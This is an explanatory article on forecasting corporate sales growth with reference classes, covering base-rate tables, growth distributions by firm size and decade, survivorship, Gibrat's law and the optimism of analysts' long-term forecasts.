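# Forecasting corporate sales growth with reference classes

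## Sales growth, reference classes and the outside view

Reference class forecasting of sales growth uses the record of similar companies to predict how fast a company's sales will rise or fall. The forecaster chooses a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the company, such as firms that once had similar sales or profit margins. The forecaster then looks up how much each of them grew over the following years and uses the spread of growth rates as the forecast. If 12 of every 100 members grew by more than 15% a year, the forecaster puts this company's chance of doing so at 12%. The general idea comes from psychology, where *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) set out a procedure for correcting expert predictions of any kind. In 2015, investment analysts began to publish tables that applied the idea to company sales.

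Sales matter to investors because the valuation of a company usually starts from them. A share, like any financial asset, is worth the present value of its future cash flows (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2014, *What Does a Price-Earnings Multiple Mean?*). Present value takes into account that a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. To estimate the cash flows, an analyst forecasts sales, multiplies them by the expected profit margin, and subtracts taxes and the investment the business needs. Small differences in growth compound over the years. A company with sales of $100 million and a steady 10% margin will earn an operating profit of $16.3 million in ten years if its sales grow by 5% a year, and $25.9 million if they grow by 10%. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016), a compendium of corporate statistics from the bank Credit Suisse, calls sales growth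 the most important driver of corporate value.

That ranking holds only if the investments behind the growth return more than the cost of capital, which is the return investors could expect elsewhere for the same risk. Mauboussin and Callahan point out that growth doesn't create value otherwise. A retailer that raises money at 8% to open shops that return 6% will report rising sales but make its owners poorer.

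Investors nonetheless pay a great deal for growth that has yet to happen. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, compared the share prices of US companies at the end of 1999 with the earnings analysts forecast for the following year. A tenth of the companies traded at 7.4 times those earnings or less, and another tenth at 53.9 times or more. Gaps that large make little sense unless investors believe they can tell fast growers from slow ones in advance.

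### Measuring growth

Sales growth is the percentage change in a firm's sales over a stated period. For periods longer than a year, analysts convert it to a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would turn the starting sales into the final sales:

CAGR = (final sales ÷ starting sales)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

Suppose a firm's sales go from $100 million to $150 million in the first year, $120 million in the second and $133.1 million in the third. Its compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is 10%, because final sales are 1.331 times starting sales and the cube root of 1.331 is 1.10. A firm that grew by exactly 10% every year would have the same CAGR, which depends only on starting sales, final sales and the number of years. A forecast's horizon is the number of years ahead it covers, and studies of sales growth mostly use horizons of one, three, five and ten years.

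Nominal sales growth includes inflation, while real growth excludes it. If sales rise by 10% while prices rise by 3%, real growth is 1.10 ÷ 1.03 − 1, or about 6.8%. Mauboussin and colleagues state all sales in 2015 dollars. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, use dollars of 1982 to 1984. The base year does not affect growth rates, because it cancels out of the ratio. However, most analysts' forecasts include expected inflation and the historical tables exclude it, so a forecaster has to convert one or the other before comparing them.

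Forecasters find similar firms by comparing them on characteristics called reference variables. Sales and past sales growth are two of these, and three more come from company accounts and the stock market. The typical values below are what Theising and colleagues found for US companies between 1950 and 2019, excluding finance and real estate.

| Reference variable | Calculation | Median | Middle half of cases |
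|---|---|---|---|
| Operating margin | Earnings before interest and taxes ÷ sales | 6.0% | −1.2% to 12.3% |
| Price-to-book ratio | Market value of all shares ÷ shareholder equity (assets minus liabilities) | 1.34 | 0.59 to 2.57 |
| Price-to-earnings ratio | Market value of all shares ÷ net income | 8.3 | −3.5 to 17.7 |

A firm that loses money has a negative margin and a negative price-to-earnings ratio, and more than a quarter of the cases with a price-to-earnings ratio had a negative one. Forecasters can also look at how a firm's operating margin has changed. For example, a rise from 8% to 11% over six years is a change of three percentage points.

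Most analysts first compare a firm with others in its industry. Industries are usually classified by Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) code, a US government code in which more digits mean a narrower business. The first two digits give the major group, for example 28 for chemicals, and the first three give the industry group, for example 283 for drugs. Theising and colleagues studied firms in 63 major groups and 250 industry groups.

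For any variable, a reference class produces a distributional forecast, which gives a probability for every range of outcomes instead of a single number. People are poor at producing such ranges unaided. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed experiments in which participants gave low and high values that they were 98% sure would bracket an unknown quantity, such as the air distance between two cities. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. A large part of the appeal of reference classes is that their ranges come from the outcomes of past cases and do not depend on anyone's feeling of confidence.

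### The reference class problem

Every case resembles many others in many ways, so it is hard to decide which ones to base a forecast on. The logician John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century with an example that *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) retells for finance. To estimate how long a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) is likely to live, one could use the record of all humans, all men, all Englishmen aged fifty or more, or all people with consumption. He belongs to every one of these groups, and each has a different life expectancy. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach was the first to call such a group a reference class, and statisticians now call the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem.

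Venn saw that the problem is mild when one candidate group contains another, as humans include Englishmen, and severe when the groups merely overlap. In the mild case, the narrower group resembles the individual more closely but contains fewer people, so its averages are less stable. Venn advised preferring the narrow group and widening it only as long as the extra cases were worth the loss of resemblance. To illustrate the severe case, he supposed that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira and nine out of ten consumptives benefit from it. These two statistics don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go. Most people would give more weight to his consumption because lungs have more to do with health than birthplace does, but they would be relying on medical knowledge that the statistics don't contain.

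The reference class problem arises for companies in two ways. First, classes can be nested. US firms include US drug makers, which include drug makers with sales under $50 million, and if the class keeps narrowing, eventually no cases are left. Second, classes can overlap. A small firm with a shrinking margin belongs both to the small firms and to the firms with shrinking margins, and the two groups may have grown at quite different rates.

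### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and Tversky were concerned that forecasters often consult no reference class at all. They distinguished singular information, which concerns the particular case, from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases. For a new novel, singular information includes the author, style and plot, while distributional information describes how novels sell. They argued that experts lean on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. Later writers call a forecast based on the particular case the inside view and one based on the record of similar cases the outside view.

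In February 2015 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said he hoped to increase sales by 50% a year for a decade, from an estimated base of $6 billion. Ten years at that rate would have brought sales to about $346 billion. Mauboussin and colleagues explain that an analyst taking the inside view of this goal models the car and battery businesses, estimating the size of each market, its likely growth, and the share Tesla might win. An analyst taking the outside view looks up how often firms of that size have grown so fast. Among firms with sales between $4.5 billion and $7 billion, none had kept up more than 35% a year for ten years, and about one in 500 had managed between 30% and 35%. According to the CFA Institute's *For Better Valuations, Avoid These Five Behavioral Mistakes* (2017), Mauboussin counted six firms in the 30% to 35% range. Those rates are adjusted for inflation and Musk's goal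 presumably was not, but with inflation at 2% a year the goal still comes to 47% in real terms. The record did not make the goal impossible, but anyone who believed in it needed a reason to expect Tesla to outgrow every firm of its size in the data.

Inside-view forecasts run high partly because small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be substantial. With ten independent hazards of 10% each, it is about 65%. Planners who judge a project piece by piece find each piece plausible and overlook the combined risk. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy and observed that it often appears even when underestimating time or cost is penalized, so wishful thinking cannot fully explain it.

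Some evidence suggests that reminding professionals of past cases changes their forecasts. Mauboussin and colleagues describe an experiment by Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer, who asked private equity investors to estimate the return on a deal they were considering. The investors then recalled two similar past deals and wrote down their returns. The estimates for current deals averaged almost 30%, while the recalled returns averaged close to 20%, and no investor expected the current deal to return less than the past ones. When given the chance to revise, more than 80% of the investors whose estimates were higher than the past returns lowered them. The result doesn't show whether the lower estimates were more accurate. Theising and colleagues also object that people who choose their own comparisons tend to pick cases that come easily to mind, which can reintroduce the bias they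 meant to remove.

### Five steps, and a gap at the first

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy first appeared in a technical report for the US Department of Defense and then, in 1979, as a journal article. It has five steps:

1. Select a reference class, a set of cases to which the present one belongs and whose outcomes the forecaster knows or can estimate.
2. Assess the distribution of outcomes in that class, both the average and the spread. For a book, that means asking how many copies similar titles sell on average and what share of them sell more than 15,000.
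3. Make an intuitive estimate from the particulars of the case.
4. Assess predictability, which is how closely estimates of this kind track what happens. Past forecasts and results give a correlation; without such records the forecaster has to judge it.
5. Correct the intuitive estimate by moving it toward the class average, further when predictability is low.

Kahneman and Tversky offered these as suggestions for better practice and said plainly that nobody had evaluated them systematically.

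The spread in step 2 and the average in step 5 both depend on the class the forecaster chooses in step 1. Kahneman and Tversky gave that choice about a page. For a new book, they wrote, the class could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or books of the same general type, such as hardcover novels. The choice involves Venn's trade-off again. The broadest class gives the best estimate of a distribution but may be too mixed to compare with the new book. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but the new book's sales could easily fall outside the range of the earlier ones. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might suit best, which is a sensible guess, but they gave no rule that would apply to other problems.

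The costs of developing two unrelated technologies are hard to compare in dollars, but it is much easier to compare the percentages by which the projects went over budget. Growth rates have the same advantage. A steelmaker and a software company may have very different sales in dollars, but a forecaster can still ask how often firms like each of them grew by 10% a year.

Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, then at Credit Suisse, applied the idea to company sales in a report that Hedge Fund Alpha's *Michael Mauboussin Research Papers* dates to 4 May 2015. It used data from 1994 to 2014 on companies in the S&P 1500, a broad US share index. The 2016 edition, written with Darius Majd, expanded the data to the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value in each year since 1950 and added tables for profit margins and earnings. The tables in both editions group firms by sales and list each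 group's base rates, or how often its members grew at each rate over each horizon. An investor can use them to look up the frequencies for companies of similar size.

Theising and colleagues knew of no earlier scheme for building reference classes for sales growth. They also found that Mauboussin and Callahan had given neither a theoretical reason for grouping firms by size nor a backtest, which compares forecasts for past years, made using only the information available at the time, with what happened. Margins, past growth or industry might be a better basis for a reference class than size. Kahneman and Tversky's trade-off is not enough to choose among them, but a forecaster could do so by testing each one on several decades of company accounts.

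## How firms' sales growth is distributed

The broadest reference class for a US company is all US companies. Theising and colleagues used 303,628 annual observations of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019 to compute sales growth over one, three, five and ten years. The first seven rows of the table give the percentage of cases in each range of compound annual growth, after inflation. The trimmed figures leave out the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of cases. The standard deviation measures how far cases typically lie from the mean.

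| Growth per year | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −25% or less | 8.7% | 5.4% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| −25% to −10% | 9.9% | 8.6% | 7.1% | 4.7% |
| −10% to 0% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 21.8% |
| 0% to 10% | 25.2% | 32.2% | 37.5% | 47.3% |
| 10% to 20% | 13.9% | 14.9% | 15.5% | 15.3% |
| 20% to 45% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 7.0% |
| More than 45% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
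| Median | 4.93% | 4.32% | 4.13% | 3.91% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.62% | 7.01% | 5.75% | 4.62% |
| Trimmed standard deviation (points) | 32.30 | 19.08 | 14.21 | 9.20 |
| Middle 95% of cases | −60% to 206% | −45% to 95% | −37% to 63% | −24% to 36% |

Median one-year sales growth was 4.93%, and sales fell in more than a third of cases. The middle 95% of growth rates ranged from −60% to +206%. A forecaster who knew only that a firm was American would have to allow for its sales tripling or falling by more than half.

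The ranges are this wide partly because most of the firms are small. The median case has sales of $67.6 million in 1982–84 dollars. Among the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value, Mauboussin and colleagues found that sales shrank by more than 25% in a year in only 1.9% of cases, against 8.7% here, and grew by more than 45% in 5.5% of cases, against 11.6% here. An analyst who applied the all-firms table to a large company would therefore overstate the chance of both a sharp fall and a sharp rise in sales.

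### Means, medians and horizons

The mean growth rate exceeds the median at every horizon because sales can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit. If one firm's sales halve, another's stay the same and a third's double, the median growth rate is 0% but the mean is 16.7%, because doubling counts as +100% and halving only as −50%.

Firms that start with almost no sales pull the mean up much further. Without trimming, the mean one-year growth rate is 115.7%, more than 20 times the median. A single firm whose sales rose from $1,000 to $10 million, an increase of 999,900%, would add 3.7 percentage points to the mean of the roughly 272,000 one-year growth rates. The median is therefore a better guide to a typical firm's growth.

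The spread narrows at longer horizons because a compound annual growth rate averages good years with bad ones. If each year's growth were independent of the year before, the standard deviation would be roughly the one-year figure divided by the square root of the number of years. The one-year figure is 32.3 points, so this rule gives 18.6 points at three years, 14.4 at five and 10.2 at ten. The actual figures are 19.1, 14.2 and 9.2.

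The match is good but partly lucky, because the trimming removes the extremes and the longer horizons include only firms that survived. A firm's growth in one year also isn't independent of its growth in other years when it comes to extreme changes. *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud, 2024) found that among 24,233 listed US firms from 1961 to 2020, very large rises and falls over two, three and four years were more common than they would be if each year's growth were independent. Some firms evidently go through good, bad or volatile periods that last several years.

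The range of annual growth rates is narrower over longer periods, but the range of possible sales is wider because the rates compound. For a firm with sales of $100 million, the middle 95% of outcomes runs from about $40 million to $306 million after one year and from $6.5 million to $2.1 billion after ten.

### A tall peak and fat tails

Sales growth does not follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that many statistical shortcuts assume, in which cases far from the average are extremely rare. *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies* (Stanley, Amaral and colleagues, 1996) examined every publicly traded US manufacturer between 1975 and 1991. It used logarithmic growth rates, calculated as the natural logarithm of final sales divided by starting sales. On this scale doubling is +0.69 and halving is −0.69, so a doubling and a halving cancel out.

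Among firms with similar sales, the growth rates followed an exponential distribution. Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behavior in economics*, a follow-up by the same group that covers 1974 to 1993, gives the formula:

p(r) = exp(−√2 × |r − m| ÷ σ) ÷ (√2 × σ)

Here p(r) is the relative frequency of the logarithmic growth rate r, m is the average rate for firms of that size, and σ is the standard deviation of those firms' rates. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the formula produces two straight lines that meet at a peak, like a tent. Each further standard deviation from the average divides the frequency by about 4. Under a normal curve, the frequency falls by a factor of 4.5 between one and two standard deviations from the average, and by a factor of 90 between four and five. The actual tails were somewhat fatter than the formula predicts.

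A normal curve is therefore too low in the middle and at the extremes. If one-year growth followed a normal curve with the trimmed mean and standard deviation in the table, 12% of cases would fall between 0% and 10%, but 25% actually do.

The normal curve's error is far larger in the tails. Among US firms with starting sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, sales growth over five years averaged 7.0% a year, including inflation, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026, *Bayes and Base Rates*). About one case in 1,000 grew by 55% to 60% a year. Under a normal curve with the same average and standard deviation, about one in 370,000 would.

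The exact frequency of such rare cases is uncertain, because the sample's 18,897 five-year periods overlap and come from only 2,229 companies. One exceptional year can raise a firm's growth rate in five of these periods. A few firms may therefore account for all of these cases, but the gap is too large for overlap alone to explain.

The distribution has this shape partly because the data mix steady firms with erratic ones. Suppose that sales growth follows a normal curve among water companies, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and another among young drug makers, with a standard deviation of 60. In the combined data, the water companies would form a tall peak around the average and the drug makers would form fat tails, although neither group has that shape alone.

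Moran and colleagues tested this idea by dividing each firm's growth by its usual volatility. This raised the share of cases in the roughly normal part of the distribution from about 70% to about 90%. The tails stayed fat, even among the largest firms, and the cause is still unclear. Forecasters can still use the differences in volatility by putting steady and erratic firms in separate reference classes, which can give a narrower range for the steady firms and a wider one for the erratic ones.

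### How the spread changes with size

Stanley and colleagues also found that the spread of growth rates falls with firm size according to a power law. The same formula held for firms whose sales differed by a factor of ten million. Amaral and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation is proportional to sales raised to the power −0.20 ± 0.03.

A firm with sales of $10 billion is 1,000 times larger than one with sales of $10 million. Since 1,000 to the power −0.20 is 0.25, the larger firm's growth rates should vary a quarter as much. If the small firm's logarithmic growth has a standard deviation of 0.40, the large firm's is 0.10. A year one standard deviation above zero growth would then mean growth of 49% for the small firm and 10.5% for the large one. Given the margin of error in the exponent, the ratio of the two standard deviations could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.31.

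Larger firms are steadier because they are more diversified, but they are much less steady than simple diversification would make them. If the large firm consisted of 1,000 independent divisions, each the size of the small firm, its growth would vary only 3% as much as the small firm's. The actual figure is 25%, which suggests that the parts of a company tend to rise and fall together. Moran and colleagues tested another explanation, that a few big products or customers dominate the sales of many large firms, but found fewer highly volatile large firms than that theory predicts. They suspect instead that a company's divisions become more closely linked as it grows, for example through shared suppliers, customers or reputation.

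Their newer data gave the same exponent, 0.20, but the very largest firms were more volatile than the power law predicts. The three-year growth rates that Mauboussin and colleagues collected flatten out in a similar way:

| Starting sales (2015 dollars) | Median growth per year | Mean growth per year | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $325 million | 11.7% | 21.2% | 40.0 |
| $700 million to $1.25 billion | 6.8% | 9.2% | 13.5 |
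| $3 billion to $4.5 billion | 5.0% | 6.4% | 11.1 |
| $12 billion to $25 billion | 3.0% | 3.8% | 12.3 |
| More than $50 billion | 1.5% | 1.2% | 10.3 |

Among firms with more than about $3 billion in sales, knowing a firm's size hardly narrows the range of likely growth, but median growth falls from 5.0% to 1.5% as size increases.

Amaral and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between size and average growth, as Gibrat's law assumes. Differences between the samples probably explain much of the disagreement. A company with sales below $325 million can join the world's 1,000 most valuable only if investors value it highly for its size, and such companies are often growing fast. More than half of the cases Theising and colleagues studied were also below that size, but the median three-year growth rate in their whole sample was only 4.3%. The 11.7% in the table is therefore a poor base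 rate for an ordinary small firm.

### Firms that disappear

Growth rates can be calculated only for firms that still report sales at the end of the period, and many do not. Theising and colleagues give survivorship rates of 97.25% at one year, 89.61% at three, 76.12% at five and 48.20% at ten. The ten-year column of the first table therefore covers only the surviving firms, which are fewer than half of the original group.

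About half of all public companies cease to exist within ten years of listing, according to Mauboussin and colleagues, mostly because they merge or another company buys them, though some go bankrupt. Amaral and colleagues found that a firm's chance of leaving the data hardly depends on its size. Other growth rates are missing because the firm entered the data too late. For example, a firm that first reported sales in 2012 cannot have a ten-year growth rate in data that end in 2019.

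The table omits the final collapse of firms that go bankrupt, so it understates the chance of a disaster. Firms bought by another company may have been thriving or struggling, so their absence could bias the figures either way.

As a rough illustration, suppose that for every 100 firms with a ten-year growth rate, another 20 went bankrupt. Counting each bankruptcy as a 100% fall in sales would raise the share of firms that shrank from 29% to 41% and lower median growth from 3.9% a year to about 2%. The survivorship rates do not separate bankruptcies from mergers, so the actual correction is unknown.

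A ten-year forecast from this table applies only if the company still exists and reports its own sales in ten years. An investor has to estimate the chance of that separately. Missing firms also complicate backtests, because testing a variable that needs several years of accounts excludes young companies.

### Changes over time

Growth rates also vary from one period to another. *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) groups five-year growth rates by the decade in which the five years began. It again uses US firms with starting sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, this time in 2025 dollars. The growth rates below exclude inflation, and the last column gives the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP).

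| Decade | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Standard deviation (points) | GDP growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4.5% | 4.1% | 5.4 | 4.2% |
| 1960s | 7.5% | 6.3% | 7.2 | 4.5% |
| 1970s | 5.1% | 5.1% | 8.5 | 3.2% |
| 1980s | 2.1% | 2.4% | 11.1 | 3.1% |
| 1990s | 4.9% | 3.9% | 12.6 | 3.2% |
| 2000s | 3.2% | 3.0% | 11.2 | 1.9% |
| 2010s | 2.4% | 2.3% | 10.2 | 2.4% |

Mean sales growth was three times as high in the 1960s as in the 2010s, and the spread of growth rates changed just as much. Growth of 15% a year was almost two standard deviations above the mean in the 1950s but less than one in the 1990s, so a 15% forecast would have been much bolder in the 1950s.

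Company sales tend to grow faster when the economy does. Mauboussin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between US GDP growth and median sales growth in the same year. But GDP growth does not explain all the variation in sales growth. GDP grew at about the same rate in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, while mean sales growth fell from 5.1% to 2.1% and then rose to 4.9%.

Because of these differences, the forecaster has to choose which period to draw cases from. The full record since 1950 has the most cases, but it includes booms and slumps that may not recur. The latest decade is closer to current conditions, but it has fewer cases and may not include both a boom and a recession.

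Inflation also changes the figures. From 1950 to 2025, firms in this size range grew by an average of 3.7% a year in real terms, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. In nominal terms, the same 19,264 cases averaged 6.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points. A forecast that a $3 billion company will grow by 7% a year, including inflation, is therefore about average, but it looks almost twice the average if an analyst mistakenly compares it with the real figures.

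Nominal base rates avoid that mistake, but they combine periods of high and low inflation. Nominal growth of 7% meant almost no real growth in the 1970s, when US prices rose by about 7% a year. In the 2010s, when inflation was below 2%, it meant real growth of more than 5%.

### What mergers do to the right tail

A company's reported sales include the sales of businesses it has bought, so a merger can look like very fast growth. In early 2001 the internet company America Online (AOL) merged with the media group Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times as large. The merged company's sales appear in the data as a continuation of AOL's, so AOL has the fastest five-year growth among US firms with starting sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, at 103% a year.

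A single acquisition can put a stagnant firm in the right tail of the distribution. If a company buys another with five times its sales, its own sales multiply by six. Over five years, that is growth of 43% a year, even if neither business grows. The acquired company drops out of the data and no longer counts among the surviving firms.

Mauboussin and Callahan examined the 25 fastest-growing cases in this size range while assessing OpenAI's sales forecasts. Most of the companies had grown mainly through mergers and acquisitions, and about half of the cases came from the 1990s. Those from this century, which include Alphabet, Block and Tesla, grew more through their own businesses. The historical frequency of extreme growth is therefore too high an estimate for a company expected to grow without acquisitions.

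## How far growth can be predicted from a firm's past and its accounts

A forecast can be narrower than the distribution for all firms only if something known today separates future fast growers from slow ones. Size and past growth are natural candidates, but under a long-standing benchmark in economics, neither predicts growth.

### Gibrat's law

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that companies grow by random percentages that do not depend on their size. In its strict form, Gibrat's law has two parts: growth is independent of size, and growth in one year is uncorrelated with growth in another. Together they make the logarithm of sales a random walk, a series that moves by an unpredictable step each year:

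ln(next year's sales) = ln(this year's sales) + m + e

Here m is the average growth rate, which is the same for every firm, and e is the firm's random shock for the year. If the law held exactly, a company with sales of $10 million and one with $10 billion would have the same expected growth. So would a company that had just grown by 40% and one that had just shrunk by 10%. The best single forecast for all of them would be m.

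*On the forecasting power of corporate sales growth determinants* (Silva and Moreira, 2023), a study from Portugal's central bank, reviews the evidence on how firm size affects growth. Early studies, mostly of large manufacturers, found that Gibrat's law, which holds that a firm's growth does not depend on its size, was a good approximation. Since the 1980s most studies have found that smaller firms grow slightly faster, perhaps because many of them have not yet reached the size at which their costs are lowest. Age explains part of the pattern, because young firms tend to be small and to grow fast. The effect of size falls sharply when researchers take age into account.

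A strict reading of Gibrat's law also requires growth rates to have the same spread at every firm size. The power law that Stanley and colleagues found contradicts this.

The evidence against the second part of the law depends on the kind of firm. Early studies of large manufacturers found that good years tended to follow good years. Later work found the opposite for small firms, whose sales are erratic. Silva and Moreira's estimates show both patterns. A medium-sized trading firm that grew 10 percentage points faster than its peers last year should grow about 1 point faster than them this year. A construction firm in the smallest size group with the same lead should grow about 1.6 points slower than its peers, probably because a builder that finishes one big contract often has no equally big one to follow.

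### Counting runs of good years

Chan and colleagues tested whether growth persists among US companies. At each year-end from 1951 to 1997, they took every US common stock in Compustat, a database of company accounts. The sample grew from 359 firms to about 6,825 and averaged 2,900. They measured growth per share and assumed that investors reinvested all dividends in the stock. Measuring growth per share removes much of the growth that comes from acquisitions paid for with new shares.

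One test of whether growth persists counts the consecutive years in which a firm's growth is above that year's median. If growth were independent from year to year, these runs would be as common as runs of heads in coin tossing. Half of the firms would beat the median in one year, a quarter in two years running, and one in 32 in five years running. A single extreme year can't produce a long run, so the test is robust to the extreme growth rates that distort averages.

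The table gives the percentage of surviving firms that beat the median every year. Operating income is before depreciation, and earnings are net income before extraordinary items.

| Years in a row | Expected by chance | Sales | Operating income | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 28.8% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
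| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Sales growth persists, unlike earnings growth. An average of 118 out of 1,878 firms had above-median sales growth five years in a row, twice the 59 expected by chance. But fewer than one firm in 100 kept this up for ten years.

Past runs also help predict the next year's sales growth. Among firms whose sales growth had beaten the median five years running, 63% beat it again the following year, compared with only 33% of firms that had fallen short five years running. For earnings, firms with five above-median years had a 52% chance of another, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

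Chan and colleagues explain why sales growth persists more than profit growth. Shifts in customer demand tend to last, and a firm can keep sales rising by opening shops, cutting prices or offering easier credit. These methods often reduce profit margins, and competitors eventually erode unusually high profits.

The runs may partly reflect lasting differences between industries. Technology and drug companies had five-year sales runs in 8.5% of cases, and some of these companies may have been in markets that grew faster than the rest of the economy. Such a difference is still useful to a forecaster as long as it lasts.

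Companies with low share prices relative to their book value had five-year sales runs in 6.9% of cases, compared with 4.7% for those with high prices, contrary to the popular idea that expensive "glamour" stocks are the consistent growers. But the cheaper companies usually pay higher dividends, and reinvesting those dividends raises their measured growth every year.

The test also covers only survivors, which may exaggerate persistence. Chan and colleagues therefore compared firms that lasted ten years with firms that lasted at least five but dropped out before the tenth. The ten-year firms had five-year sales runs in 6.6% of cases and the dropouts in 4.5%. Both figures are above the 3.1% expected by chance, so survival does not explain all of the persistence.

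### What accounts and share prices add

Chan and colleagues then tried to predict growth from nine variables at once:

- sales growth over the past five years
- earnings relative to share price
- return on equity multiplied by the share of earnings the firm keeps
- research and development (R&D) spending relative to sales
- whether the firm is in a technology or drug industry
- book value relative to market value
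- the share's return over the past six months
- analysts' long-term growth forecasts
- dividend yield, which is the annual dividend divided by the share price

The table gives the R² of these regressions, the share of the variation in growth between firms that the variables explain.

| Horizon | Sales | Operating income | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 3 years | 9.8% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
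| 5 years | 11.8% | 3.7% | 3.1% |

Sales growth is again the easiest to predict, but an R² of 11.8% narrows a forecast very little. The standard deviation of the errors is √(1 − 0.118), or 94%, of the standard deviation of growth itself. Theising and colleagues found a trimmed standard deviation of 14.2 points for five-year growth, which this would reduce to about 13.3. The real gain was probably even smaller, because Chan and colleagues fitted a new regression to each year's outcomes, which a forecaster would not have known.

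Dividend yield had the clearest link to five-year sales growth. Each extra percentage point of yield was associated with growth about 0.5 points a year slower, presumably because companies with few opportunities to expand pay out more of their profits. Firms that spent 10% of sales on R&D grew about 0.9 points a year faster than firms that spent nothing. Past sales growth helped to predict the next year's growth but added almost nothing over five years once the regression included the other variables. Analysts' forecasts and share prices probably already reflect a firm's record.

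Valuation ratios predicted earnings growth much less well than investors might expect. Chan and colleagues sorted firms into ten groups by how much their earnings grew over the following five years. Earnings in the fastest-growing group rose by 41.7% a year, but investors had valued these firms cheaply at the start, with a median ratio of book value to market value of 0.88, against an average of 0.69 for the other groups. Five years later the ratio had fallen to 0.56, so prices rose after the growth had happened. Share prices were of some use in predicting sales growth. A firm with a book-to-market ratio of 1.0 grew its sales about 1.3 points a year more slowly over five years than an otherwise similar firm with a ratio of 0.5.

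### Analysts' long-term forecasts

Analysts use far more information about a company than a nine-variable regression includes. Chan and colleagues sorted firms into five groups by their expected long-term earnings growth, taken from IBES, a database of brokers' estimates, and tracked them between 1982 and 1998. The table gives medians, with actual growth measured over five years.

| Group | Forecast earnings growth per year | Actual earnings growth per year | Actual sales growth per year | Dividend yield |
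|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest forecasts | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Second | 10.2% | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Middle | 12.3% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Fourth | 15.1% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| Highest forecasts | 22.4% | 9.5% | 9.9% | 0.1% |

Analysts' forecasts were too high in every group, and the most optimistic ones missed by the most. Analysts expected the top group's earnings to grow 16.4 percentage points a year faster than the bottom group's, but the actual gap was 7.5 points. The true gap may be even smaller, because about 38% of the top-group firms that survived the first year had disappeared by the fifth, compared with 23% in the middle group, and the missing firms had probably done worse than the rest.

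The analysts ranked the groups in roughly the right order, and sales growth rose steadily from the lowest group to the highest. But dividend yields, which are publicly available, gave much the same ranking. In the regressions for long-term growth, analysts' forecasts were about as useful as the dividend yield.

Chan and colleagues suggest that analysts look for evidence that confirms their enthusiasm for fashionable companies. Analysts also work for brokerage firms, which earn commissions from clients' trades and fees from companies for investment banking. In mid-2001 analysts expected long-term growth of about 18% a year for US companies and 11% for companies of similar size elsewhere, where the links between research and investment banking were thought to be weaker.

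These forecasts were for earnings, so they don't measure how far analysts overestimate sales. Sales forecasts could well be less biased, since sales are easier to predict.

### A test on 189,000 small firms

Most of this evidence comes from listed US companies. Silva and Moreira studied 189,000 Portuguese firms, nearly all of them private, using about 1.2 million annual growth rates from 2008 to 2021. The median firm had seven employees and sales of €541,000. They estimated a linear model on growth up to 2017 and tested its one-year forecasts on 2018 to 2021. Their benchmark, based on Gibrat's law, was the same growth rate for every firm.

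The benchmark's average error was 0.234 on the logarithmic scale, and the model's was 0.223, which is 4.9% lower. An error of 0.223 means that actual sales were about 25% above the forecast or 20% below it. A simpler model based only on the previous year's growth had an average error 0.6% higher than the benchmark's. Assuming that the previous year's growth would repeat gave an error 43% higher than the benchmark's.

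The next table gives the estimated effect of several characteristics on growth, and how much each one reduced the average forecast error relative to the benchmark. Except for overdue debt, each effect compares firms at the 95th percentile of the characteristic with firms at the 5th.

| Characteristic | Estimated effect on growth | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Larger size | −2.3 points | Under 0.1% |
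| Greater age | −0.9 points | Under 0.1% |
| Higher profitability than industry peers | +3.2 points | Under 0.1% |
| Faster growth in inventory last year | +8.5 points | 0.4% |
| Faster growth in employees last year | +7.3 points | 0.3% |
| Larger increase in debt last year | +5.5 points | 0.3% |
| Overdue bank debt | −10.4 points | 0.2% |

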